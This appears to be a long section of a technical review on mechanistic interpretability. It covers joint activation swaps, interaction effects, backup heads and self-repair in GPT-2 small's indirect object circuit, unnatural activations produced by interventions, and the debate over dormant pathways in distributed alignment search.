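Llama represents the sum in several parts, as points on circles with different periods, including 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share the same point. On the circle with period 2, all even numbers share one point and all odd numbers share another. A single circle with a small period can't identify the sum, but several together can narrow it down.

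Feucht and colleagues changed several of these circles in the same run. For "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. They moved the activations on each circle to the position for 6, which should change the answer to June. Changes like this mostly shifted probability towards the intended answers. If they had changed only the circle with period 2, it would have indicated an even number while the others still indicated 7.

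To steer the model, the researchers made each circle's radius ten times larger than normal, so the result doesn't show that ordinary values would be enough. They also found two neurons that write to the circle with period 2. Setting both to zero moved probability from the correct month to the neighbouring months, as we would expect if this circle helps the model choose between adjacent numbers.

The study did not test taking the starting month from one source and the number of months from another. Swapping each variable alone worked well just before the model adds them, so that would be a natural place to try the combined swap.

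### Adding, depending and taking turns

The six studies differ in how their variables combine and in how much they changed at once:

| Study | Changed in one run | How the effects combine |
|---|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues | Name and position, through four whole heads | Roughly add in logits |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Three signals, through one whole vector | Roughly add in the scores, with some interactions |
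| Prakash and colleagues | Two sites that may need to match | Depend on each other |
| Juan and colleagues | Two parts of a subspace, from separate donors | Depend on each other and affect successive digits |
| *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* | One variable at a time | The phase sets the direction of later changes to the count |
| Feucht and colleagues | One variable at a time, but several circles for the sum | The sum comes first and the month later |

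When the effects of single swaps add, we can use them to predict the effect of a joint swap, provided that we measure them on the right scale. Effects on logits may add even when effects on answers do not, because the answer changes only when another option's logit becomes the highest.

When effects depend on each other, single swaps can mislead a search as well as a test. PLOT, for example, chooses sites by the effect of swapping each one alone. At layers 24–31 of Llama-3-70B, those swaps would not reveal the visibility information at either the added sentence or the question, so the results would give researchers no reason to try swapping both together.

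Testing variables that act at different times requires measuring enough of the output to capture each one's effect. In Gemma4-12B, a score based only on the first digit would show almost no effect from the hidden part, even though that part often determines the second digit when the readout part changes too.

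## Measuring interactions and finding backup parts

When the effects of two changes do not add, we can measure by how much. This takes four runs of the network: one with neither change, one with change A, one with change B, and one with both. Let Y be the output we measure, such as the probability of an answer. The effect of a change is the amount by which it lowers Y. The interaction effect is the joint effect minus the two separate effects:

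interaction = [Y(neither) − Y(both)] − [Y(neither) − Y(A)] − [Y(neither) − Y(B)]

which simplifies to

interaction = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(neither) − Y(both)

For hierarchical equality, let Y be 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". If both pairs match in the base, Y starts at 1, becomes 0 when either relation is flipped alone, and stays at 1 when both are flipped. The effect, measured as the drop in Y, is therefore 1 for each single flip and 0 for the joint flip, so the interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 = −2.

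The interaction also equals how much one change alters the effect of the other. Flipping the right relation has an effect of 1 by itself and −1 after we flip the left one, so the difference is again −2.

The result depends on the scale of Y. Suppose there are two possible answers, the right one leads by 4 logits, and each change lowers its lead by 3. The leads with neither change, the first alone, the second alone and both are 4, 1, 1 and −2, so the interaction is 0. The probabilities of the right answer are 0.98, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.12, which give an interaction of 0.36. If we record only whether the answer is right, the outputs are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the interaction is 1.

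### The indirect object circuit

Researchers have studied interactions most closely in the part of GPT-2 small that completes the earlier sentence in which John gives an apple to Mary. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads:

- Nine heads in the early layers detect that "John" has appeared before. They include four *induction heads*, which respond to repeated text.
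- Four *S-inhibition heads* carry this information to the last token. These are the heads whose name and position signals Mueller and colleagues modelled.
- Three *name movers* copy a name to the output. The S-inhibition heads steer them away from "John", the subject, so they mostly copy "Mary".
- Two *negative name movers* lower the score of the name that the name movers raise.
- Eight *backup name movers* matter mainly when the name movers are missing.

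All the figures for this circuit below are changes in Mary's lead over John, in logits.

### What a single patching score contains

To score a head, researchers usually run the model on the normal prompt but replace that head's output with its output on a *corrupted* prompt. The *patching score* is the resulting drop in the right answer's lead. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) showed that this score combines two quantities.

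Their corrupted prompts used the same sentence with three different names, so no name appeared twice. They made four runs for each head. Here, one change corrupts the head and the other corrupts everything around it:

patching score = Y(nothing corrupted) − Y(only the head corrupted)

pure effect = Y(everything but the head corrupted) − Y(everything corrupted)

The patching score is the head's effect when the rest of the network processes the normal prompt. The pure effect is its effect when the rest processes the corrupted prompt. The difference between them is the head's interaction with the rest of the network, so

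patching score = pure effect + interaction with the rest

This interaction has the opposite sign to the one defined at the start of the section, because it subtracts the head's effect in the corrupted network from its effect in the intact one. For the equality outputs it would be +2. We use *cross-interaction* for the original definition applied to two chosen parts, or groups of parts, of a network.

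Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged each quantity over 1,000 pairs of prompts. In the table, L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Head | Role | Pure effect | Interaction with the rest | Patching score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
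| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 has the largest pure effect of all 144 heads, but the interaction cancels almost all of it, so its patching score ranks only 12th. L9H6 ranks 2nd by pure effect but 142nd by patching score. A researcher who kept only the heads with the highest patching scores would therefore discard L9H6, which is one of the three name movers.

Ranking by pure effect would miss other heads, such as L5H5, which has the second-highest patching score but almost no pure effect. Its pure effect is probably so low because the corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so restoring information about a repeated name gives the name movers nothing useful to copy.

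### When interactions are small

Every head in a transformer has a bypass, because the residual stream and the other heads carry information around it. Later layers receive the sum of the head's output and whatever came through the bypass. If their response to this sum is not linear, the head's effect can depend on what the bypass carries. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved a limit on the size of this interaction:

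|interaction with the rest| ≤ ‖change in the head's output‖ × ‖change in the bypass‖ × maximum curvature

Both changes are how far the activations move between the normal and corrupted prompts. Curvature measures how quickly the output's slope changes as the activations move.

For example, suppose the later layers receive a single number and square it. The number starts at 0, the head adds 3 and the bypass adds 2. The output is 0 with neither, 9 with only the head, 4 with only the bypass and 25 with both, so the interaction is 25 − 9 − 4 + 0 = 12. The curvature of the square function is 2 everywhere, and multiplying it by the two added amounts also gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. If the later layers multiplied the number by 5 instead, the outputs would be 0, 15, 10 and 25, and the interaction would be 0.

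The choice of corrupted prompt therefore matters. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between patching scores and pure effects was 0.996 on a verb-agreement task in which the two prompts differed by one word. On the indirect object task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three new names. In larger models, the correlation fell as low as 0.15 on the indirect object task and 0.10 on a task about comparing years.

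Similar prompts make the two rankings agree, but they can also hide parts of the circuit. With swapped names, all four induction heads would rank below the top 26 by patching score, because both prompts contain a repeated name.

Toy models can give a misleading picture of interactions. Tracr compiles short, human-written programs into transformers, which researchers use to test methods for finding circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 of these transformers and found essentially no interaction in 99. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

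Tracr gives each variable its own subspace, perpendicular to the others, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only when an operation combines the patched variable with something else that differs between the prompts, for example by comparing two counts. A search method that does well on models built with Tracr may therefore fail on a trained network, where interactions are common.

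### The effect of a whole set

When an experimenter changes several heads in one run, Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that the joint effect is

effect of a set = sum of the patching scores + sum of the cross-interactions of all subsets with two or more heads

Three heads form three pairs and one triple. To get the triple's term, we subtract the single scores and the pair terms from the effect of removing all three heads. Suppose three heads supply the same answer and any one of them is enough. Removing one or two has no effect, so all the single scores and pair terms are 0. Removing all three lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the triple's term is 1.

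A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets of two or more, far too many to measure separately. But we can treat a group of heads as a single part and measure its interaction with another group. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this for the indirect object circuit and the other 118 heads, replacing their outputs with those from the corrupted prompt:

| Heads replaced | Drop in Mary's lead |
|---|---|
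| 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

The separate effects add up to 6.19, but replacing all 144 heads lowered the lead by only 3.68. The difference, allowing for rounding, is the cross-interaction of −2.52. For 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, replacing all the heads lowered the lead less than replacing the circuit alone.

Replacing the heads outside the circuit therefore lowers Mary's lead by 1.44 if the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 if the experimenter has already replaced the circuit. A common test of a circuit is to remove everything else and see how much of the behaviour survives. This test measures the drop of 1.44 but cannot show that the effect reverses once the circuit is replaced.

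Cross-interactions between pairs of heads give some idea of how the heads work together. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier head in the circuit had negative cross-interactions. The strongest was −0.503, between L8H6 and L5H5. Replacing either of these heads reduces the other's effect, as we would expect if L8H6 passes on information from L5H5. Serial variables behave similarly, since changing the later one hides a change to the earlier one.

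Parts that do overlapping work can have positive cross-interactions. In the task about years, GPT-2 small has to continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Removing the feed-forward block in layer 1 lowered the score for suitable numbers by 0.374, and removing the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate drops.

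A positive cross-interaction can mean that one head depends on another, rather than that the two overlap. To interpret the sign, we also need to know whether each head helps or harms the answer. For example, the cross-interaction between L8H6 and L10H7 is +0.630, but L10H7 is a negative name mover, so it harms the answer. Replacing L8H6 changes L10H7's patching score from −1.25 to −0.62. L10H7 does less harm without L8H6, so it depends on L8H6 instead of backing it up.

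### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by removing the three name movers and looking for heads that then became important to the answer. They selected eight using a threshold they described as arbitrary, and only four of them behaved much like name movers.

Also in 2023, McGrath and colleagues removed a layer from Chinchilla 7B, another language model, and reported that later layers compensated. They called this the *Hydra effect*, after the mythical monster that grows new heads. Researchers now call this kind of compensation *self-repair*.

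In 2024, Rushing and Nanda attributed part of self-repair to normalization, which rescales the remaining activations after a component is removed, and part to a few late neurons that normally oppose an earlier head. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) calls their study the most systematic on the subject.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much of the behaviour the backup heads preserve. They removed heads by setting their outputs to zero. The original lead was 2.57.

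| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all 11 heads lowers the lead by almost twice the sum of the effects of removing each head alone. If we treat the name movers and the backups as two parts, their cross-interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. Removing the backups lowers the lead by 0.30 with the name movers present, but by 1.02 when the name movers have already been removed.

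The eight documented backups supply only about half of the compensation. The name movers added 2.52 directly to Mary's lead before they were removed. After the removal, the backups' direct contribution rose by about 1.1, from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the remaining 133 heads rose by about 1.2, from −0.77 to 0.39. These 133 include the two negative name movers, which may have had less to counteract once the name movers were gone.

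### Conditional co-ablation

If a backup has no effect until another part fails, we cannot find it by removing one part at a time. Gong and colleagues give a simple example in which the output is

q + (1 − q)b

Here q is 1 if the main part works and 0 if it does not, and b is 1 if the backup is present. When q is 1, removing the backup does not change the output, and the output's slope with respect to b is 0, so neither measurement distinguishes the backup from a part that does nothing. When q is 0, the output equals b, so removing the backup lowers the output from 1 to 0.

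Conditional co-ablation looks for parts that become more important after a particular removal:

1. The researcher supplies the main set of heads, such as the three name movers.
2. The program removes each other head from the intact model and measures how much the output changes.
3. It removes the main set, then again removes each other head in turn and measures the further change.
4. It subtracts the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 3, and ranks the heads by the result.

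To measure the size of a change, the method looks at the whole vocabulary instead of just "Mary" and "John". If removing a head lowers the logit of token i by vᵢ, and the intact model gives that token a probability of pᵢ, the size is

Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²

where v̄ is the average of the vᵢ, weighted by the same probabilities. Likely tokens count for more, and shifting every logit by the same amount counts for nothing, since it would not change the probabilities.

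The change in a head's effect between steps 2 and 3 combines all its interactions with the main set, without separating them. With three name movers, these interactions involve three pairs, three triples and one set of four. The method takes 283 runs for 141 candidate heads, not counting the initial run of the intact model.

Gong and colleagues tested whether the method ranked the eight known backup heads above the other candidates. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other candidate. Random ranking would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

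| How heads are ranked | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Effect of removing it after the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

The method's top eight heads included only four of the known backups, and its top 20 included about six. But the known list may be incomplete, so the researchers also tested whether the top eight compensated for the loss of the name movers. They removed the name movers and held the top eight at their original outputs, so that these heads could not respond. This lowered the lead by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the known backups and 0.27 for random heads.

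The AUC depended on the choice of main set. Removing any of 16 other groups of three heads did about as much damage, but using these groups as the main set lowered the AUC to about 0.40. Preventing normalization from rescaling the activations raised the AUC from 0.941 to 0.983, so rescaling does not explain the result.

The intact model does contain some clues about the backups. Ranking its heads by how closely the size of their output followed that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93. The top eight heads from this ranking were a worse match for the known backups when the researchers removed them along with the name movers and compared the results with removing the known backups.

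The evidence from other tasks is weaker. The method's scores agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of main set, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, removing the heads the method chose along with the main induction heads did more damage than removing random heads instead, and in five of those models it also did more damage than removing the next-strongest induction heads.

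The type of removal may also affect which heads look like backups. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the name movers' outputs with those from corrupted prompts, three of the four backups that most resemble name movers showed almost no change in their patching scores. L11H2 changed the most, going from lowering Mary's lead by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

### Counterweights that were already there

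One explanation for self-repair is that a backup switches on when another part fails. Ahmad and colleagues argued that some apparent backups are *counterweights*, parts that respond to an earlier part all the time. Removing the earlier part removes the signal that held down the counterweight's contribution, so the contribution rises and researchers may think the counterweight has just become active.

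To tell these explanations apart, they changed an earlier part by controlled amounts, which they call doses. They used pairs of inputs with opposite answers, such as a true statement and a matching false one. A dose of 1 leaves the part at its normal value, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two inputs, and −1 sets it to its value on the other input, as in an ordinary swap.

If the part's value is a on the base and a′ on the other input, setting it to v gives a dose of

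λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2

Suppose a neuron has a value of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so m is 4. Setting it to 2 is a dose of −1. Setting it to 0, as researchers often do to remove a neuron, is a dose of −2, which goes beyond a full swap. Replacing it with its average over many inputs gives a different dose for each pair. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses for average values in GPT-2 and found that they fell outside −1 to 1 in 8% of pairs for L9H9 and 40% for L9H6.

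They then measured how much a later part contributed to the right answer at each dose, and fitted a straight line:

contribution = own contribution + γλ

If γ is negative, the part is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the earlier signal gets weaker. If γ is positive, the part passes the signal on. In Qwen2.5-7B, one neuron has γ = −1.16 and an own contribution of −1.78 on true statements. The line gives −2.94 at the normal dose, −1.78 at dose 0 and −0.62 after a full swap. The neuron opposes the right answer at all three doses, but less as the signal weakens, so an experimenter who saw only the first and last values might wrongly conclude that it had partly repaired the answer.

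In the main experiments, four language models judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues changed these neurons and studied 81 later directions. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. All 81 directions were chosen because they raised or lowered the scores of words related to truth, so the share of counterweights may be different among other directions.

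The lines also predicted the responses at doses of ½ and −½, which the researchers had left out of the fit, accounting for 65–91% of the variation, depending on the model. But a curve through the same three doses predicted them better, so there is stronger evidence for a gradual response than for an exactly straight one. The response levels off beyond a full swap.

In GPT-2, they applied the same method to two name movers, L9H6 and L9H9. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers had a reliable and roughly linear response, and all seven were counterweights. The negative name mover L10H7 was by far the strongest, at γ = −0.886, followed by the backup L11H2 at −0.127. This fits the earlier finding that a large part of the compensation came from outside the documented backups.

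The response of the other negative name mover, L11H10, was curved when the researchers changed only the two name movers. When they also changed L10H7 by the same dose, the response became almost straight and its slope went from −0.07 to −0.27, which showed that L10H7 had been masking much of the response.

Gong and colleagues' results also suggest that backup heads respond gradually. When they reduced the name movers' outputs to zero in four equal steps, the average effect of removing a backup head rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These increases are nearly equal, whereas a backup that switches on only after a failure should show a sudden jump.

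A gradual response is still an interaction, because the effect of one part depends on the state of another. In the straight-line formula, a full swap of the earlier part changes the later part's contribution by −2γ. So the gap between 0.67 and 1.30 remains under the counterweight argument, which offers a different explanation of what the backup heads were doing before the removal. The main evidence comes from one task, so some parts of other networks may still switch on suddenly.

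### Choosing heads as a set

Conditional co-ablation starts with a known set of heads and looks for others that compensate for it. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) tried to build a good set from scratch by testing its members together.

They gave Pythia-410M, a language model from 2023, prompts containing 200 letters, each B or C, and measured whether it preferred "various" or "successful" as the next word. Neither word was correct, but the preference changed with the number of Bs. They wanted to find the attention heads responsible for the difference in preference between prompts with 50 and 150 Bs.

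The search first shortlists 192 of the model's 384 heads by their direct contribution to this difference, then cuts them to 48 by testing each one separately. It then builds a set one head at a time, adding whichever head gives the best score for the whole set. The score is the average of two measures:

removal = 1 − |difference left after setting the heads to zero| ÷ |original difference|

recovery = 1 − |original difference − change produced by the swap| ÷ |original difference|

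To measure recovery, the researchers replace the heads' outputs with their average outputs from prompts with the other number of Bs, and average the results in both directions. For example, if the original difference is 2, removal leaves 0.4 and the swap produces a change of 1.5, the two measures are 0.8 and 0.75. The set's score is their average, 0.775.

The sets contained 1 to 12 heads, depending on the order of the letters, and removing them eliminated 65.5–91.6% of the difference. Scoring whole sets helped only a little, improving the score for sets of eight heads by 0.006 to 0.039 over a simpler method that ranks heads one by one.

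The heads also mattered outside the artificial task. Li and colleagues chose eight heads using strings of letters with "yes" and "no" as the possible next words. They removed these heads while the model judged which of two conclusions had more supporting reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points when they removed random heads from the same layers.

The search can account for interactions between a new head and those already in the set, but it can still miss a backup because the first two stages may filter out a head that has no effect by itself. It can also miss two heads that work only as a pair, since adding either one alone would not improve the score.

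### From heads to variables

The four-run formula uses only outputs, so it also works for swaps of two subspaces, as does the formula for larger sets. The limit based on curvature applies if both subspaces belong to the same activation vector, because the swaps then move that vector by two separate amounts, which play the same role as the changes in the head and the bypass. Perpendicular subspaces can still interact, because later layers may multiply or compare the two variables.

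We interpret interactions between variables differently, because the causal model predicts how large they should be. In the constructed AND network with a leftover value, the output should be 1 when neither variable is set to 0, and 0 when either or both are, for an interaction of −1. But the network also outputs 1 when both are set to 0, for an interaction of −2. An interaction of −2 would be correct for hierarchical equality, but here it reveals the fault. To test an alignment, we should therefore compare the predicted and measured interactions for each combination of inputs instead of looking for an interaction of zero.

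Averaging can hide the interaction. If the base answer in hierarchical equality is "true", the four outputs are 1, 0, 0 and 1, but if it is "false", they are 0, 1, 1 and 0. The interactions are −2 and +2, which average to zero if both cases are equally common. Measuring the probability of the base's original answer instead of "true" avoids this problem.

Conditional co-ablation would need a similar adjustment, because it compares the sizes of effects but not their directions. Flipping the right relation changes the output by 1 whether or not we have flipped the left one, so the method would measure no growth in the effect even though the two variables interact strongly.

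Removing a head is also different from swapping a variable. In a causal model, the carry can be 0 or 1, but it can't be missing. Suppose a network keeps a spare copy of the carry and uses it only when the main copy is missing. Setting the main copy's activations to zero might trigger the spare, but swapping in a valid carry from another input would not. If the network instead always combined the two copies, swapping only the main one could fail even with the right alignment. An experimenter could check for this by swapping in both copies from the same source input.

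Heads and variables do not match one to one. For example, the four S-inhibition heads share two variables. A cross-interaction between two heads could therefore come from two different variables or from two copies of the same one. The experiments on GPT-2 changed whole heads, so they cannot distinguish between these cases.

The true-or-false experiments come closer to testing variables, because most of the later parts that Ahmad and colleagues studied were single neurons or other fixed directions. In models with two main neurons, a small change to both affected the later parts by more than the sum of the separate effects. But Ahmad and colleagues chose these directions by the words the directions promote or suppress, whereas DAS fits directions to the variables of a causal model. The gradual response they found may not hold for subspaces that DAS learns.

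## Changes that put the network in states it never reaches

Suppose a network stores countries and continents in separate subspaces of one activation vector. With 100 countries and 6 continents, there are 600 possible pairs, but only 100 occur, because each country lies on one continent. An experimenter who sets the two variables separately can create the other 500, such as France in Asia. The later layers never processed such activations in training, so we may learn little from their response about how they handle ordinary inputs.

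A single swap can cause this problem, for example by moving "Asia" into a prompt about France. A joint swap raises the risk because it combines parts of more inputs. Suppose the vector also holds the country's language. If the experimenter swaps only the continent, France and French still match. If the experimenter swaps in the country from a prompt about Peru and the continent from one about Japan, the vector holds Peru, Asia and French, no two of which belong together.

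Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Swapping coordinates is guaranteed to produce a natural activation only if every combination of the coordinates' natural values is natural.

### How far a joint swap moves an activation

Joint swaps also tend to move the activation further. If k changes are perpendicular and each has length a, Pythagoras' theorem gives the length of the total change:

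√(a² + a² + … + a²) = a√k

Four changes therefore move the activation twice as far as one, and nine move it three times as far. Larger changes also allow larger interactions, according to the curvature bound in the previous section.

Combining values from different inputs can produce an activation outside the natural range, even if each value is ordinary on its own. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius r, with the source at (r, 0) and the base at (0, r). Taking the first coordinate from the source and keeping the second from the base gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre. With k coordinates, each from a source where that coordinate is at its maximum, the distance from the centre is r√k. Replacing the whole vector with one from another input may move it further from the base, but the result is still a natural activation.

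### Measuring the departure from natural activations

Grant and colleagues measured such departures with the *earth mover's distance*, the lowest average distance that the points in one set must move to match those in another. They compared activations after an intervention with natural activations that have the values the intervention was supposed to produce. As a baseline, they compared natural activations with each other.

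Grant and colleagues tested three methods. The first adds the difference between two average activations, the second replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and the third applies Boundless DAS to the price task. All three produced activations further from the natural ones than the baseline did. They point out that this does not make the methods invalid, because some departures are harmless.

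If the next layer multiplies a direction by zero, a change along that direction cannot affect the output. Later layers may also respond only to whether a value is positive. Suppose a subspace that feeds such layers holds 3 when another variable is high and 1 when it is low. A swap can pair 1 with a high setting of the other variable. No input produces that pair, but the output is the same as it would be with 3.

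A departure is harmful when it works through a part of the network that is silent on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues built a small example in which four numbers (a, b, c, d) feed three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)  
u₂ = max(0, b − 0.5)  
u₃ = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network answers "A" if the units add up to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. The natural activations for A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates u₁, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates u₂. Those for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate none of the units. None of the four activates u₃.

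To turn B into A, we add the difference between the two averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the units output 0, 0 and 0.5. The network outputs "A", as intended, but only because of u₃, which does not contribute to its ordinary outputs.

The same change can have different effects in different contexts. In an extended version of the network, a third answer, "C", has a score of u₃ + v − 1, where v comes from the context. After the change, "A" has a score of 0.25. If v is 0, "C" scores −0.5 and the answer is still "A". If v is 0.9, "C" scores 0.4 and becomes the answer, although it would score −0.1 without the activity in u₃. A test that used only contexts with a low v would miss this.

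### Training swaps to stay close to natural activations

To reduce such departures, Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS loss. For each swap, they take inputs that already have the intended values and average their activations. If h̄ is this average and h\* is the activation after the swap, the new loss is

L = L(DAS) + ε[½‖h\* − h̄‖² − ½cos(h\*, h̄)]

The first part of the new term penalizes distance from the average, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. The weight ε sets how much the term counts. On the price task, small values of ε brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA.

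They also tried applying the term to each variable's subspace separately, without the DAS loss, on artificial activations with two meaningful dimensions and 16 noise dimensions. Along the meaningful dimensions, the earth mover's distance was 0.032 with the DAS loss and 0.007 with the new loss, while IIA was nearly perfect with both (0.997 and 0.999). The new loss also worked better when they trained the alignment on one group of classes and tested it on another with different spacing. Across 30 alignments, the distance in training accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on the new classes.

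Grant and colleagues swapped one variable at a time, so their results do not show how well the method works for joint swaps. The original term would be hard to use for a joint swap, because no input has France as its country and Asia as its continent, so there is nothing to average. The separate version needs only examples of France and of Asia. It could keep each value ordinary, but the combination would still be one that no input produces.

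### The dispute over dormant pathways

A swap may also succeed by using a pathway that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) made this argument in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, with a network that copies its input x to its output through three neurons:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x  
output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The first neuron varies with the input but is *disconnected* from the output. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it could change the output but is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output.

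If the base is x = 1 and the source is x = 5, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output of 5. Swapping h₁ or h₂ alone leaves the output at 1. But swapping along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ spreads the difference of 4 in h₁ equally over both neurons. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap succeeds completely, although it doesn't change h₃, the neuron that normally determines the output.

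Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the task in which John gives an apple to Mary. The S-inhibition heads pass the position of John's name to the name movers through the residual stream. The feed-forward block in layer 8 lies between them and contributes little to the task. Its 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of the block's dimensions are disconnected from its output.

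The researchers used DAS to find one direction for the position in this block and another in the residual stream. The table shows how much of Mary's lead over John each swap removed, with the share of answers that changed to "John" in brackets. A figure above 100% means John led on average after the swap.

| What the swap replaces | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
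| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Whole vector | −8% (0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

In the feed-forward block, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and swapping the whole vector slightly increases Mary's lead. In the residual stream, all three swaps have similar effects. There, Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as disconnected if the name movers' attention does not read it. They concluded that the feed-forward direction was an illusion and the residual-stream direction was genuine. They also found an effective direction in the feed-forward block after replacing its weights with random numbers, so finding one was not evidence that training had put the variable there.

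In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" and showed that the genuine direction in the small network also fails the test. The output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1), so the part of h₃'s direction that affects it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along that part without rescaling it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Natural activations often vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a useful subspace may well contain some of those directions.

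They also questioned the experiments. A swap that changes 4.2% of answers would normally count as failing to find the variable. Mary's lead can shrink by half without changing the answer, for example when her probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had reported a similar effect for factual recall, but they trained and tested each of those directions on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce the source's answer, so its success isn't evidence of a more interesting variable.

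The reply exposes a weakness in the test but does not remove the original worry. Neither successful swap in the small network produces a natural activation, since h₁ and h₃ are always equal on real inputs. After the h₃ swap, the only mismatch is in a disconnected neuron, whereas after the diagonal swap, the output depends on a neuron that no input activates. Makelov and colleagues concede that this contrast assumes that single neurons are meaningful units, because rotating the hidden layer can make the two directions trade roles. In GPT-2 they rely instead on the boundary between the feed-forward block and the residual stream, which is harder to dismiss. The two sides also shared an author, Atticus Geiger, who signed the reply and co-authored the version that Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) published under the same title.

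### A part with more effect than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) later compared learned directions with swaps of the whole vector. A whole-vector swap involves no training, so it shows what the network itself passes on from that site.

Swapping along one direction can change the output more than swapping the whole vector. Suppose the source differs from the base by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Swapping the whole vector raises the output by 1. Swapping along a direction tilted by 22.5 degrees moves the activation by (0.854, 0.354) and raises the output by 1.207. Swapping the rest of the vector would move the activation by (0.146, −0.354) and lower the output by 0.207. If the output depended only on the second coordinate, swapping the whole vector would do nothing, but swapping along the 45-degree diagonal would raise the output by 0.5,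 which is another case of the dormant pathway.

In six models with up to a billion parameters, DAS with its usual loss had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS had an effect even though swapping the whole vector, alone or together with one other part of the sentence, had no significant positive effect. These DAS effects were mostly small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input and nine in ten below 43%.

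The training objective caused much of the excess. At the last vector before the output, DAS typically had 1.64 to 3 times the effect of replacing the whole input, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, rather than to maximize the probability of the source's answer, the two effects typically differed by 3%.

These results support Makelov and colleagues' claim that a learned direction can act where the network normally passes on almost nothing. The results also weaken the case for searching in the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues advise, because all of these sites were in it. But the small effects at most of the 4,300 sites fit Wu and colleagues' point that such a direction would often fail an ordinary accuracy test.

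### Steering in several directions at once

Studies of *steering* show what can happen when researchers make several changes together. Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a trait, such as warmth. The vector is usually the difference between average activations with and without the trait. Steering adds the same amount whatever the current value is, so it can overshoot more easily than a swap, which installs a value that some input produced. Steering failures therefore suggest that joint swaps could also fail, but not how often.

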